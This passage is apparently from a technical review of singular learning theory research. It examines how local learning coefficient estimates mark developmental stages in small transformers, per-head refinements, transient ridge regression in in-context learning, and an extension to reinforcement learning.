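Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to all four of these choices. The forum summary of their work, *stagewise development in neural networks*, says stages can be discovered automatically, which is true only after someone has chosen the settings. Checkpoint spacing also mattered in the real runs. For the regression model, they saved 100 checkpoints about 5,000 steps apart, which alone would have missed the whole first stage. They also saved 90 logarithmically spaced checkpoints, which covered that stage.

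### Why a plateau should mark a boundary

The justification is that the posterior jumps between regions of parameter space as the number of examples grows. Each region has its own LLC, which governs the free energy, so a plot of the LLC against the number of examples would show level stretches joined by jumps. Each level stretch would be a phase.

Hoogland and colleagues apply this picture to training, with training steps in place of examples and a single network in place of the posterior. They call this an analogy and say that Bayesian inference and neural network training differ in many ways. The proportions of plateau and change also differ. The transformers' LLC estimates change most of the time and level off only briefly, so the plateaus mark the boundaries and the long stretches of change between them are the stages.

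The LLC's definition requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues were surprised that the estimates behaved well anyway, and admitted in the 2024 version that "our methodology goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations". They speculated that the estimator might be measuring the LLC of another function that has a critical point at the current parameters, but they had no derivation.

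If training passed close to a critical point at each boundary, the loss should level off there too. It does at the first two boundaries of the regression model, but the language model's test loss has no clear plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues said they did not expect neural networks in general to follow the standard picture, in which training moves from one critical point to the next. Their stages are therefore not necessarily dynamical transitions in Murfet's sense.

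The standard picture does seem to fit some transformers. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies transformers trained to predict the next token from the few tokens before it, using statistics they must infer from the input. The test loss of one such model levels off near the losses of simpler predictors that use fewer preceding tokens. The paper argues mathematically that these simpler solutions are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero. This explains plateaus in the loss but does not establish that the LLC estimate has plateaus in the same places.

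The falling stages are harder to fit into the Bayesian picture. Hoogland and colleagues describe them as moves to a region with similar loss and lower complexity. But without its constant terms, the free energy formula rules out a transition between regions of equal loss, so any such transition depends on the constants. For example, if the later region's LLC is lower by 2 and its constant is higher by 12, the free energies are equal when 2 log n = 12, at n of about 400. Such transitions are possible, but the constants are difficult to calculate for a transformer. In all three falling stages the test loss also dropped, by between 0.05 and 0.18, which makes the earlier region even less favored.

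### Following the outputs

The 2024 version used a second method that does not involve the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues called it essential dynamics, after a technique for studying the motion of proteins. They ran every checkpoint on the same inputs and put each checkpoint's outputs in one long list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these lists varied most over training. Keeping three directions turns the training run into a curve in three-dimensional space. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had already drawn such curves in 2022, for transformers with up to 13 billion parameters.

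The method looks for vertices, points where a curve follows a circle unusually closely. The parabola (t, 1 − t²) has one at its top, where t = 0. Its squared distance from the point (0, 1/2) is 1/4 + t⁴, which barely changes while t is small, so the top of the parabola nearly follows a circle around that point. Each point on the training curve represents a set of network outputs, so the centre of the circle represents a function that the network stops approaching and, for a while, moves partway around. Hoogland and colleagues called such a centre a form and thought of it as a heuristic that the network learns on the way to a better solution. They accepted a form only if the curve had a vertex or a sharp point at the same moment in all three pairwise plots, with centres that agreed.

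The language model had two forms, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The boundary at 8,500 fell within the period Hoogland and colleagues assigned to the first form, and the one at 900 had no counterpart. The regression model had four forms, at about 2,500, 34,500, 106,000 and 169,000. They matched the first three to the boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000 and took the last as a sign of a possible substage. No form matched the boundary at 320,000. The agreement is only rough, especially for the regression model's first pair, whose steps differ by a factor of 2.5.

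PCA can also produce turning points from pure noise. If a point takes a random walk in a space of many dimensions for a time T, its first two principal components approximately follow cos(πt/T) and cos(2πt/T). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola with its vertex halfway through the walk. Hoogland and colleagues knew of this problem and recommended treating such curves as the null hypothesis. They also required the plots to agree, which gives some protection. The third component follows cos(3πt/T), and plotting it against the first gives an inflection at the halfway point instead of a vertex, so the random walk fails the test there.

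The method in the early 2025 revision omits essential dynamics and divides training by the LLC estimate alone. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA again, as joint trajectory PCA, which pools the outputs from several training runs before computing the components. The runs differ in the number of distinct regression tasks in their training data. Pooling gives them common axes, which separate analyses would not, so it is possible to see directly whether two runs followed the same path before diverging. The components still reflect the largest variations in the outputs, so an important change that affects few outputs may not appear.

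### Other seeds and other measures of flatness

A boundary that appeared in only one training run might be an accident of that run, so Hoogland and colleagues trained each setting with five different random seeds. In the regression model, the boundaries fell at slightly different steps, but the stages came in the same order. The language models' training also divided similarly across seeds. In the later regression experiments of *Dynamics of Transient Structure*, the LLC estimate again rose and fell gradually with brief plateaus in between, and all runs except those with very few tasks had an early plateau.

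Repeating the sampling at the same checkpoints measures the noise in the estimates. For the regression model, the standard deviation between repeated estimates averaged 4.2, which is small compared with the rise of 149 in the second stage but larger than the change of 3.6 in the fifth. Smoothing over many checkpoints can reveal a trend smaller than the noise in any one estimate, but the procedure gives no probability that a particular boundary is real. Late in the language model's training, the estimates were so noisy that the researchers chose not to look for further stages there.

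They also asked whether a simpler measure of flatness would find the same boundaries. For the regression model, they computed the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) and its largest eigenvalue. Both statistics rose with the LLC estimate early in the second stage, but from about step 20,000 they fell while the estimate kept rising. The Hessian statistics and the LLC estimate all fell in the first part of the third stage, and the Hessian statistics began rising again at around step 120,000.

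In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues judged that the Hessian revealed two of the four boundaries, but in the revision they counted three as missed. The change shows how much reading boundaries off a curve depends on judgement. The turn at 120,000 is close to the boundary at 126,000, and the one at 20,000 is close to a candidate substage at 23,000. The Hessian statistics therefore carry some information about development, but they do not mark the same stages. Hoogland and colleagues attribute this to the steepest directions dominating both statistics. They made the comparison only in the regression model, so it is unknown whether the Hessian would have done better on language.

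### Measures designed for a known mechanism

Researchers who know what a network is learning can measure it directly, using what are often called progress measures. One example is the prefix-matching score, which measures how much attention a head pays to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. It rises when induction heads form. Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that progress measures can reveal steady progress while the loss seems flat, and Nanda and colleagues used them in 2023 to track transformers learning modular arithmetic.

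A progress measure is easier to interpret than an LLC estimate and usually takes much less compute, but researchers have to know which mechanism to look for. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC can show that something is changing before anyone knows what it is. Researchers still need specific measures to find out what changed.

The specific measures can also detect changes that the stage boundaries don't identify. Near the start of the language model's second stage, the heads that later became induction heads began to read from the outputs of first-layer heads, thousands of steps before their own attention patterns changed. Nothing about the boundary at step 900 indicated a connection to induction.

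Some changes begin in the middle of a stage. In the regression model, the vectors that represent the inputs started to collapse into fewer dimensions around step 23,000. The LLC estimate kept rising, but more slowly, so the original threshold did not mark a boundary there. In a one-layer language model, by contrast, the LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, which created an extra boundary. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this boundary closely, and the behavioural changes they could identify all came at step 900.

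The estimate is also limited because it is one number for the whole network. If one part becomes more degenerate while another becomes less so, the two effects can cancel, leaving the curve level during a substantial reorganisation. Detecting such a reorganisation requires separate estimates for the parts.

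## 2024: what happened inside each stage of two small transformers

A stage boundary marks a pause in the LLC estimate but does not show what the network was learning before and after it. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore measured particular behaviours and components across the training checkpoints of both transformers. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the first version of their study, they found an interpretable change in eight of the ten stages.

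### How a transformer copies from its context

A transformer holds a vector for each token of its input and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier tokens attention weights, which add up to 1, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current vector.

Two heads in successive layers can form an induction circuit. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the language model in this study splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". In the first layer, a previous-token head at "ley" attends to the token before it and records in the vector for "ley" that this token was "urs". When "urs" appears again later in the text, an induction head in the second layer attends to the first "ley", because its vector records that it followed "urs", and raises the probability that "ley"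 comes next. The circuit works for any repeated pair of tokens, even in names that never occurred in training, so it is a simple form of in-context learning.

Researchers at Anthropic had described this circuit in 2021 and 2022 in transformers that contain only attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues chose the same architecture to compare their results with that earlier work. Their language model has two layers with eight attention heads each. These layers hold about 16% of its 3.36 million parameters, and most of the rest convert tokens into vectors and back. They trained it on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of varied text.

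### The language model

In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. The bigram score measures this by comparing the model's predictions with the frequencies of two-token sequences in the training data. The score was best around step 900, when the cross-entropy was 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. The first 900 steps make up less than 2% of training but account for 2.33 of the 4.47 total drop in test loss. The model's vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, about a tenth as many as the vocabulary it was taken from, which makes each pair of tokens more frequent. Hoogland and colleagues think this may have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent.

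In the second stage, which ended at step 6,500, the model began to use the order of the tokens. It has a learned vector for each position in the input. To test whether the model used these vectors, the researchers set them all to zero and measured the test loss. Before step 900, this made almost no difference at any of the 13 positions they checked. From then on, it raised the loss.

Once the model could identify the token just before the current one, it could learn longer sequences, such as "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on". To get a list of common sequences, the researchers split entries from GPT-2's much larger vocabulary into the model's own tokens. The n-gram score is the average loss at the nth token of ordinary text, divided by the loss at the last token of these common sequences. The division corrects for any general improvement from having more context. For sequences of three and four tokens,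 the score rose from about 1 to several times that.

The position vectors also became more regular. By step 6,400, one direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation among them, compared with about 61% for a random walk. They therefore lay close to a line, possibly a curved one, which would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

The first half of the induction circuit appeared in the third stage, which ended at step 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues ran the checkpoints on 10,000 sequences of random tokens, which lack the regularities of language, and measured each head's attention from the last token to the token before it. This previous-token score began to rise for two of the eight first-layer heads and kept rising in the next stage.

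In the fourth stage, up to step 17,000, two second-layer heads became induction heads. The evidence is their prefix-matching score, again measured on random sequences that each contained one repeated token. The model's in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, fell at the same time. A lower score means that the model gains more from the extra context. The score could also fall because predictions at the 50th token got worse, but the overall test loss dropped by 0.40 in this stage.

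The researchers identified the four heads of the circuit partly by composition scores, which measure how much one head's output overlaps with what a later head reads. The induction heads' connections to the two previous-token heads began to form early in the second stage. These connections remained in the third and fourth stages, while the induction heads' connections to other first-layer heads weakened.

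Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage, which takes up the last two thirds of training. Their companion post, *stagewise development in neural networks*, labelled it "final convergence" in March 2024. That label is doubtful, because the test loss fell by another 0.34, nearly twice as much as in the third stage, and in three of the five training runs the stage split in two when judged by the LLC estimates. The model was evidently still learning something that the metrics did not capture.

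### The regression model

The regression transformer has two layers of four heads and includes the feedforward layers that the language model lacks. In each sequence it has to infer a linear function with four random coefficients, one for each component of x. The inputs and coefficients come from standard Gaussians, so the average of y² is 4, plus 0.125 for the noise. Every batch consisted of new sequences, and training used 128 million in all.

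By step 1,000, the model had learned to predict roughly zero for every input. This is the best guess for a model that ignores the context, because the coefficients average zero. The average squared prediction reached its minimum of 0.1 slightly after the boundary. A network might also give outputs near zero because its weights are small, so the researchers looked at other models, trained on fixed sets of tasks whose average was not exactly zero. The predictions of these models came closer to those of the average task than to zero. The comparison is imperfect, because those models had a higher maximum learning rate and by mistake lacked a matrix in their attention layers. Still, it supports the idea that the network first learned the average task.

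In-context learning developed in the second stage, which ended at step 40,000 and saw the test loss fall by 2.21. Two scores measured it, the change in loss from the first input to the fourth and the change from the fourth to the eighth. Because the task has four unknown coefficients, the first few examples mainly help the model identify the task, and later ones help it average out the noise. At the start of the stage, the model got better on early inputs but worse on later ones. The second score levelled off at around step 23,000, but the first kept improving until the end of training. Several heads also settled into fixed patterns in this stage, such as attending to the previous token whatever it contained.

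In the third and fourth stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, the model continued to improve slightly on typical sequences but became less robust. Hoogland and colleagues found that its performance deteriorated on inputs drawn with more than about three times the usual variance. It kept improving on tasks with unusually large coefficients, so the weakness was specific to large inputs. The 2024 version describes this as "over-fitting" to the input distribution (the quotation marks are in the paper), but it was not overfitting in the ordinary sense, because the model never saw the same sequence twice.

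The internal change in these stages affected layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and variance and then multiplies each component by a learned weight. In the last layer normalisation module, a large fraction of the 64 weights went to zero, so the model's prediction came to depend on only a handful of components. In the fourth stage, weights in earlier modules also went to zero, most clearly in the module before the first attention layer. The researchers had used neither weight decay nor dropout, the usual techniques for keeping networks simple, so the optimiser or the architecture must have driven the weights to zero. They found no significant change in the fifth stage, in which the loss fell by only 0.029.

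### How strong the match is

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages and then searched for changes that coincided with them. A network changes throughout training, so a researcher who tries enough metrics will find some change in almost any long stretch. The study would be more convincing if they had chosen the metrics beforehand or compared the LLC boundaries with arbitrary ones.

However, the choice of metrics was partly constrained, because the prefix-matching score and the in-context learning score came from 2022 work at Anthropic. That work also found that a transformer with no attention layers learns bigrams, while deeper ones learn more complex strategies. The single training run followed a similar order, which gives some independent support for the account of the first, third and fourth stages.

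The quality of the match also varies. It is best at step 900 in the language model, where the bigram score reaches its minimum, the position vectors begin to matter and the n-gram scores start to rise. Elsewhere it is looser:

- The previous-token scores rose on both sides of the boundary at step 8,500, which therefore falls in the middle of the circuit's formation.
- The regression model's performance on large inputs declined mainly between steps 75,000 and 130,000, so the decline started well inside the third stage.
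- Some of its layer-normalisation weights began to shrink halfway through the second stage.

Other training runs had similar boundaries, but Hoogland and colleagues caution that their interpretations apply to the particular runs they analysed.

Another, simpler explanation for the order of the stages is that some abilities depend on others, as a commenter had suggested in 2023 for S-shaped loss curves. A model cannot learn three-token sequences well until it uses positions, and an induction head cannot find matches until a previous-token head has written the information it reads. These dependencies predict much of the order in the language model without reference to the posterior or degeneracy. They do not predict how the LLC estimate will change, so the two explanations are compatible, but the order alone is weak evidence for singular learning theory.

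In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues described the justification for their method as empirical. Their working hypothesis was that at each stage boundary, part of the model is at a critical point for part of the data. They did not test this directly, but the language model at step 900 is consistent with it, since it was then close to the best possible predictor from the current token alone.

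### From "drives" to "and"

The study's title changed twice. The first version, from February 2024, had a title about in-context learning. The second was called *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The third, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, replaced "Drives" with "and". A workshop paper on the language model by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, used "reveals", which implies only that the geometry is useful for detecting stages.

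"And" is the more accurate word for these results. The LLC depends on the weights and the data distribution, so a large reorganisation of the weights will usually change it. The estimates would therefore probably move when an induction circuit forms, even if degeneracy had no influence on training. The study doesn't include the experiment needed to show that degeneracy drives development, which would change degeneracy independently and test whether development changes as a result.

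In the final version, Hoogland and colleagues described their findings as suggestive evidence of a link, and wrote that establishing a causal link was "beyond the scope of this paper". Their theoretical arguments that collapsing weights should increase degeneracy require the weights to reach exactly zero, and other changes might have contributed to the fall in the estimates. A causal account would also need a theory relating Bayesian learning to SGD. The companion post of March 2024 had gone further, stating that the existence of stages in more realistic models "validates a major prediction of SLT".

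### Stages in which the estimate falls

The LLC estimate fell in three of the ten stages: the language model's third and the regression model's third and fourth. The regression model's two falls together reversed more than a third of the rise in its second stage. All three falls are unlikely to be noise, because the regression model's are about 3 and 10 times the standard deviation between repeated estimates, and the language model's third stage appeared in all five training runs.

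The usual picture of staged learning, in which each solution is more complex than the last, does not predict stages in which complexity falls. The free energy formula allows such stages only through its constant terms. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that they may arise from differences between Bayesian inference and gradient training, and call a full theoretical account an open problem. Later work tried to explain them by a tradeoff between loss and complexity.

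The companion post loosely interprets a falling stage as compression, in which the model discards information and moves towards a simpler way of achieving the same performance. In one precedent, Angelica Chen and colleagues had found that two measures of complexity spiked when a language model acquired syntactic structure. The regression model seems to fit the description, since it became somewhat worse on unusual inputs while many of its weights went to zero.

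How much a collapsing weight lowers the LLC depends on where it is in the network. Suppose a layer-normalisation weight g multiplies one component of a vector, and k later weights multiply the result. The output depends on k products, each containing g. While g is nonzero, the data determine all k products, which add k/2 to the LLC. If the best value of g is zero, every product is zero whatever the later weights are. The data then determine only g, which adds 1/2.

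In the regression model's final module, only one later weight per component affects the prediction, so k = 1 and the contribution is 1/2 both before and after the collapse. In the module before the first attention layer, each component feeds 192 weights, so the collapse of one component could lower the LLC by as much as 95.5. Other redundancies in the network would make the real change smaller. This simplified count is consistent with the larger fall in the fourth stage, when the collapse spread to the module before the first attention layer. It also suggests that the collapse of the final module, the most pronounced one in the third stage, would not by itself have lowered the LLC.

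It could still have lowered the estimate, which depends on curvature even where the LLC does not. With the sampler settings used for this model, a direction in which the loss is w² adds 0.45 to the estimate in theory, while a direction in which the loss is 0.01w² adds only 0.05. The estimate can therefore fall when weights lose influence on the loss, without any increase in degeneracy as the theory defines it. Shrinking the weights in the final module has this effect, because the loss becomes less sensitive to each weight as the others shrink.

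Nobody had a comparable candidate explanation for the fall in the language model, and the companion post called it mysterious. Hoogland and colleagues guessed that it had something to do with interactions between heads. If the similar fall in their one-layer model before step 900 had the same cause, that cause cannot be only the link between previous-token heads and induction heads, because that link requires two layers. In both models the fall came just before a visible bump in the loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues later estimated the coefficient for individual heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025).

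## 2024 to 2026: measuring single components and explaining why stages occur

Hoogland and colleagues estimated only one LLC per checkpoint for their whole language model, so changes in different parts could cancel out. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues published separate estimates for each of the model's 16 attention heads. Two later studies used the free energy formula to explain why networks pass through stages.

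### Two refinements of the coefficient

The LLC depends on which parameters are allowed to vary and on the data that define the loss, and Wang and colleagues change one or both.

To define the weight-refined LLC, researchers hold every weight fixed except those of one component, such as an attention head. The coefficient is the rate at which the volume of low-loss settings of that head's weights shrinks as the loss tolerance falls. To estimate it, they run SGLD on those weights alone.

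The data-refined LLC uses the same trained network but a loss computed on a different data set, such as computer code. The sampler's gradients and the average loss then both come from that data set.

The coefficients of the parts do not add up to the coefficient of the whole. The hidden unit with loss (ab − 1)² has λ = 1/2 at a = b = 1. If b is fixed at 1, the loss is (a − 1)², so a alone has a coefficient of 1/2, and by symmetry so does b. The parts sum to 1 because a fixed parameter cannot compensate for changes in the other. The sum can also be less than the full coefficient. For the loss a²b² at the origin, fixing either parameter at 0 makes the loss zero for every value of the other, so both refined coefficients are 0, while the full one is 1/2. A head's coefficient therefore describes how tightly the loss constrains its weights given the rest of the network.

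Changing the data can also distort the estimate. The definition assumes that no nearby setting has a lower loss, but a network trained on general text need not be at a minimum of the loss on code. Suppose the loss on code is (w − 0.1)² and training left w at 0. With nβ = 30, no pull and a perfect sampler, the estimate is 0.2 instead of 0.5, because the loss at the starting point is already 0.01 above the minimum.

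### Sorting the heads

Wang and colleagues first worked out, without using the LLC, what each head does. They replaced a head's output with its average, a procedure called mean ablation, and searched 100,000 samples of text for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. A program then checked whether each token completed a repeated sequence, a pair of brackets or a common phrase, and the researchers inspected the results by hand.

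| Type of head | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 |
| Induction | 0 | 2 |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four here, which may have gaps between them. The multigram heads are all the heads that did not fit another type.

The researchers then estimated each head's weight-refined LLC throughout training. The 16 curves started similar and gradually diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types in the table. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher estimates by the end of training, while the induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low ones.

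The match is informative because the two classifications used different information, but it is fairly easy to get because 11 of the 16 heads belong to one type. The paper reports that the LLC estimates outperformed several measures based on the Hessian and the Fisher matrix. In a short podcast interview, Hoogland told Filan (2024, *38.2*) that he thought a number of other techniques could also sort the heads.

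The theory did not predict this result. It implies that a head whose weights need more precise values has a higher coefficient, but it does not specify which types of head will form or imply that heads of the same type will share a curve. Wang and colleagues say that the coefficient's relation to function was not obvious in advance.

The post *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports that the model's LLC estimate falls as its heads specialise, so specialisation does not always raise the coefficient either. A rising estimate may therefore be a sign of memorisation more than of structure in general.

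### The same heads on code

Wang and colleagues predicted that the data-refined estimates would be higher for induction heads on code, because code constantly repeats variable names and syntax. They also predicted lower estimates on code for heads that had memorised phrases common in ordinary prose but uncommon in code. Both predictions were correct.

By the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on general text, but one had a much higher estimate on code. The researchers inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the inference, since removing this head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, while the predictions most harmed by removing the other head were less syntactic.

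The curves on code also suggested that the two heads had formed several thousand steps apart. To check, the researchers ablated each head in turn and measured in-context learning with the other still working. In-context learning improved at different times for the two heads, in the order the curves had suggested.

These predictions succeeded, but they come from interpreting the LLC as the amount of information a head holds about patterns in the data. They do not use the free energy formula or concern the order of stages. They are evidence that the refined estimates are useful measurements, regardless of how SGD relates to the posterior.

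### A circuit for nested brackets

The refined estimates also led to a new finding. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model would have to displace some of the simple multigrams it had memorised earlier as it learned more complicated ones. To track the simple ones, they measured the loss on data generated by a one-layer transformer. Such a model can predict only fairly simple sequences, so a head's estimate on its data should reflect what the head has learned about those sequences.

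From the third stage of training, these estimates fell for the multigram heads in the first layer but kept rising for those in the second. The fall was surprising because ablation indicated that the first-layer heads dealt mainly with multigrams throughout training. The researchers proposed that these heads were forgetting some simple sequences and starting to pass information to the second layer, which could then handle harder patterns. One such pattern is nested brackets, where the square bracket in "( [" must be closed before the round one.

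They tested this proposal with tools that do not involve the LLC. One second-layer head specialised in brackets and quotation marks, which made up 98% of the tokens whose predictions worsened most when the head was removed. A first-layer head affected a different set of multigrams at step 8,500, but by the end of training it affected tokens similar to those of the second-layer head.

The best evidence comes from path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves other connections intact. Wang and colleagues removed the contribution of the first-layer multigram heads from the input of the bracket head only. This raised the loss on sentences with nested brackets, starting at about the time they expected the heads to change roles. On sentences with unnested brackets, it hurt performance during the fourth stage but made little difference by the end of training. Consistent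 with this, composition scores showed that from the fourth stage, the second-layer multigram heads read increasingly from the outputs of the first-layer ones.

Wang and colleagues call this arrangement the multigram circuit. The LLC estimates led them to look for it, but the evidence that it exists comes from ablation and path patching. Hoogland told Filan that the group had confirmed the movement of particular multigrams between layers in a handful of cases, and said, "We still don't fully understand this model".

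### A general solution that disappears

None of this explains why a network would learn one solution and then replace it with another. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Liam Carroll and three co-authors studied a case in which both solutions are known exactly. They trained transformers with about 2.65 million parameters to perform linear regression in context. Each input contained 16 noisy examples of a linear function with eight coefficients.

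The researchers varied the number of different functions, or tasks, in the training data. For each transformer, they drew a fixed set of M tasks and trained it only on sequences from that set. M ranged from 1 to 32,768. They trained another model with a new task for every sequence.

A transformer can handle this data in two ways. Ridge regression fits the coefficients to the examples while penalising large values, and works on any task. The specialised solution stores the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. At this noise level, raising a task's total squared error by 1 divides its weight by about 55. The specialised solution is the best possible predictor on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

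Madhur Panwar and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that some of these transformers get better on new tasks and then worse again. Carroll and his co-authors mapped where this happens:

| Number of tasks M | What the transformer learned |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | the specialised solution directly |
| 6 and 8 | the specialised solution, after a slight move towards ridge regression |
| 16 to 128 | something close to ridge regression, then the specialised solution |
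| 182 and 256 | something close to ridge regression, then a mixture |
| 362 or more | ridge regression, which it kept |

The turn away from ridge regression came later when there were more tasks. In runs of 150,000 steps, performance on new tasks was best at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

### The tradeoff between loss and complexity

Carroll and his co-authors explain these results with the free energy formula. Ridge regression is the same algorithm for any number of tasks, so its LLC should stay the same. The specialised solution has to store every task, so its LLC should grow with M. As M grows, its loss advantage over ridge regression also shrinks, because a large set of tasks drawn from a Gaussian is hard to tell apart from the Gaussian itself.

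With very few tasks, the specialised solution should have both lower loss and lower LLC, so the posterior never favours ridge regression. With an intermediate number of tasks, the specialised solution has lower loss but higher LLC, so the posterior favours ridge regression until n is large enough.

The switch can quickly move later, as two examples with invented numbers illustrate. If the specialised solution's loss is lower by 0.1 and its LLC is higher by 10, the free energies cross at about 650 samples, ignoring constants. If its loss is lower by only 0.01 and its LLC is higher by 20, they cross at about 19,800 samples. With enough tasks, training would end before the switch happened.

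The explanation therefore requires the specialised solution to have a higher LLC than ridge regression at the values of M where ridge regression is transient. The researchers could not calculate these LLCs, so they estimated them from the finished transformers. For small M, the specialised solution's estimated LLC was below that of the ridge solution. It rose with M and passed the ridge value at about the point where ridge regression became transient.

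The crossing might not have appeared, and the explanation would then have had to rely on the constant terms. But the researchers already knew about the transience, so the theory explained it after the fact and the LLC estimates tested one consequence of the explanation. A looser principle would lead to the same expectation. Panwar and colleagues had suggested that training is biased towards simple solutions, and memorising more tasks is more complex by almost any measure. The formula adds an account of why the preference changes over time.

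Other explanations do not need a posterior. For a related classification task, Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy proposed a model in which a network acquires in-context learning faster than it memorises labels, and later loses it under certain kinds of regularisation. The LLC estimates do not rule out a similar difference in speed here.

### Where the explanation falls short

The specialised solution's LLC should keep rising as the number of tasks grows, but the estimates level off above 32 tasks. Carroll and his co-authors suggest that the transformers may only partly implement the specialised solution. The estimates for that solution come from fully trained transformers that saw few tasks, and the sampler's chains had also not fully settled for those transformers.

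Ridge regression should also give way eventually for every finite M, because the specialised solution always has a lower loss. Yet transformers with 362 or more tasks never left it. The researchers consider several reasons:

- The network may be too small to implement the specialised solution well enough. However, 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 coefficients, a tiny number compared with 2.65 million parameters, though using them for prediction takes parameters too. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds.
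- Training may have been too short. But with 256 tasks, performance on new tasks peaked at step 29,700, which left 120,000 steps for specialising.
- The network may lose its ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with a general fall in the LLC estimates, and in the earlier regression model such a fall accompanied the collapse of many weights to zero.
- Gradient training may simply differ from Bayesian inference on this point.

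They reach no conclusion. The last possibility would limit the explanation most, since the analogy with the posterior would then hold only for some values of M.

LLC estimates made during training are also mixed. A transformer's estimate should rise when it moves from a simple solution to a complex one. The estimate did spike at about the right time for some of the smaller values of M in the transient range. For larger values, the spike was weaker or absent. The general fall in the estimates may have hidden a spike, but the clearest sign of the proposed mechanism is still missing in part of the range where the mechanism should operate.

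### Regret in place of loss

The third study applied the theory to reinforcement learning and derived its predictions before describing the experiments. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets rewards for its actions instead of correct answers to imitate. The network computes a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's regret is how far its expected total reward falls below the highest that any policy could get.

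Watanabe's theory starts from the probability a model assigns to data, but reinforcement learning uses rewards, which are not probabilities. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to this setting by giving an episode with regret g a likelihood proportional to e^(−g), following an established analogy between control and inference. The posterior is then proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nGₙ(w)), where φ(w) is the prior and Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the policy's regret from n episodes.

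The estimate needs a correction because other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent, may have produced the episodes. Elliott and colleagues multiply each episode's regret by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If an episode has two moves, each with probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.8 under the new one, the factor is (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the calculation doesn't require them.

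With these definitions, they prove a free energy formula of the familiar form:

Fₙ = nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms,

where λ is now the LLC of the regret. The main assumption is that no episode can do better than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in a game of chance, where a lucky player beats the best expected result. The original version of the paper stated this assumption incorrectly; Edmund Lau found the error and the revised version corrects it.

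A transition between stages starts from a policy that is locally but not globally best. At such a policy, the theorem needs an extra condition, similar to relative finite variance, which has to be verified for each case.

The units of reward are also arbitrary, unlike the scale of the loss in supervised learning, which is fixed by the probabilities. Doubling every reward doubles the differences in regret but leaves λ unchanged, so the posterior switches at half the value of n/log n. The critical number of episodes therefore depends on the choice of units, which makes it difficult to compare with the number in an actual training run.

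Elliott and colleagues therefore make only qualitative predictions. Training should move between plateaus through sudden drops in regret, and the LLC estimate should rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen stages in reinforcement learning, so the rise is the more informative prediction. Together, the drops and rises would form the same opposing-staircase pattern that Chen and colleagues had found in the small autoencoder.

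### A mouse, a grid and some cheese

In the experiment, a mouse tries to reach a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The reward shrank by 2% for each extra step. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

The policy, which a convolutional network computed, usually went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. It then took a shortest path towards the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase:

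| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Towards the corner | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Both predictions held in this setting, which the researchers had chosen because it gave the largest proportion of runs with two transitions. In some other settings, the networks skipped the middle phase.

As in the MNIST experiment, the absolute numbers mean little because the sampler was exploring much worse solutions than the trained one. It used nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 implies that the sampled policies had an average regret about 0.33 higher than the trained policy, in a game where the highest possible return is 1.

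The LLC estimate also seems to capture more than the regret. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the two are linearly related across the three phases and rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001), but a nonlinear decreasing curve could still connect them. Two other observations are more convincing. In every run, the estimate fell gradually during the last phase even though the policy and its regret hardly changed. And when the researchers re-estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the last two phases both have zero regret, the estimate often still jumped or changed slope at the transition, although these estimates were much noisier.

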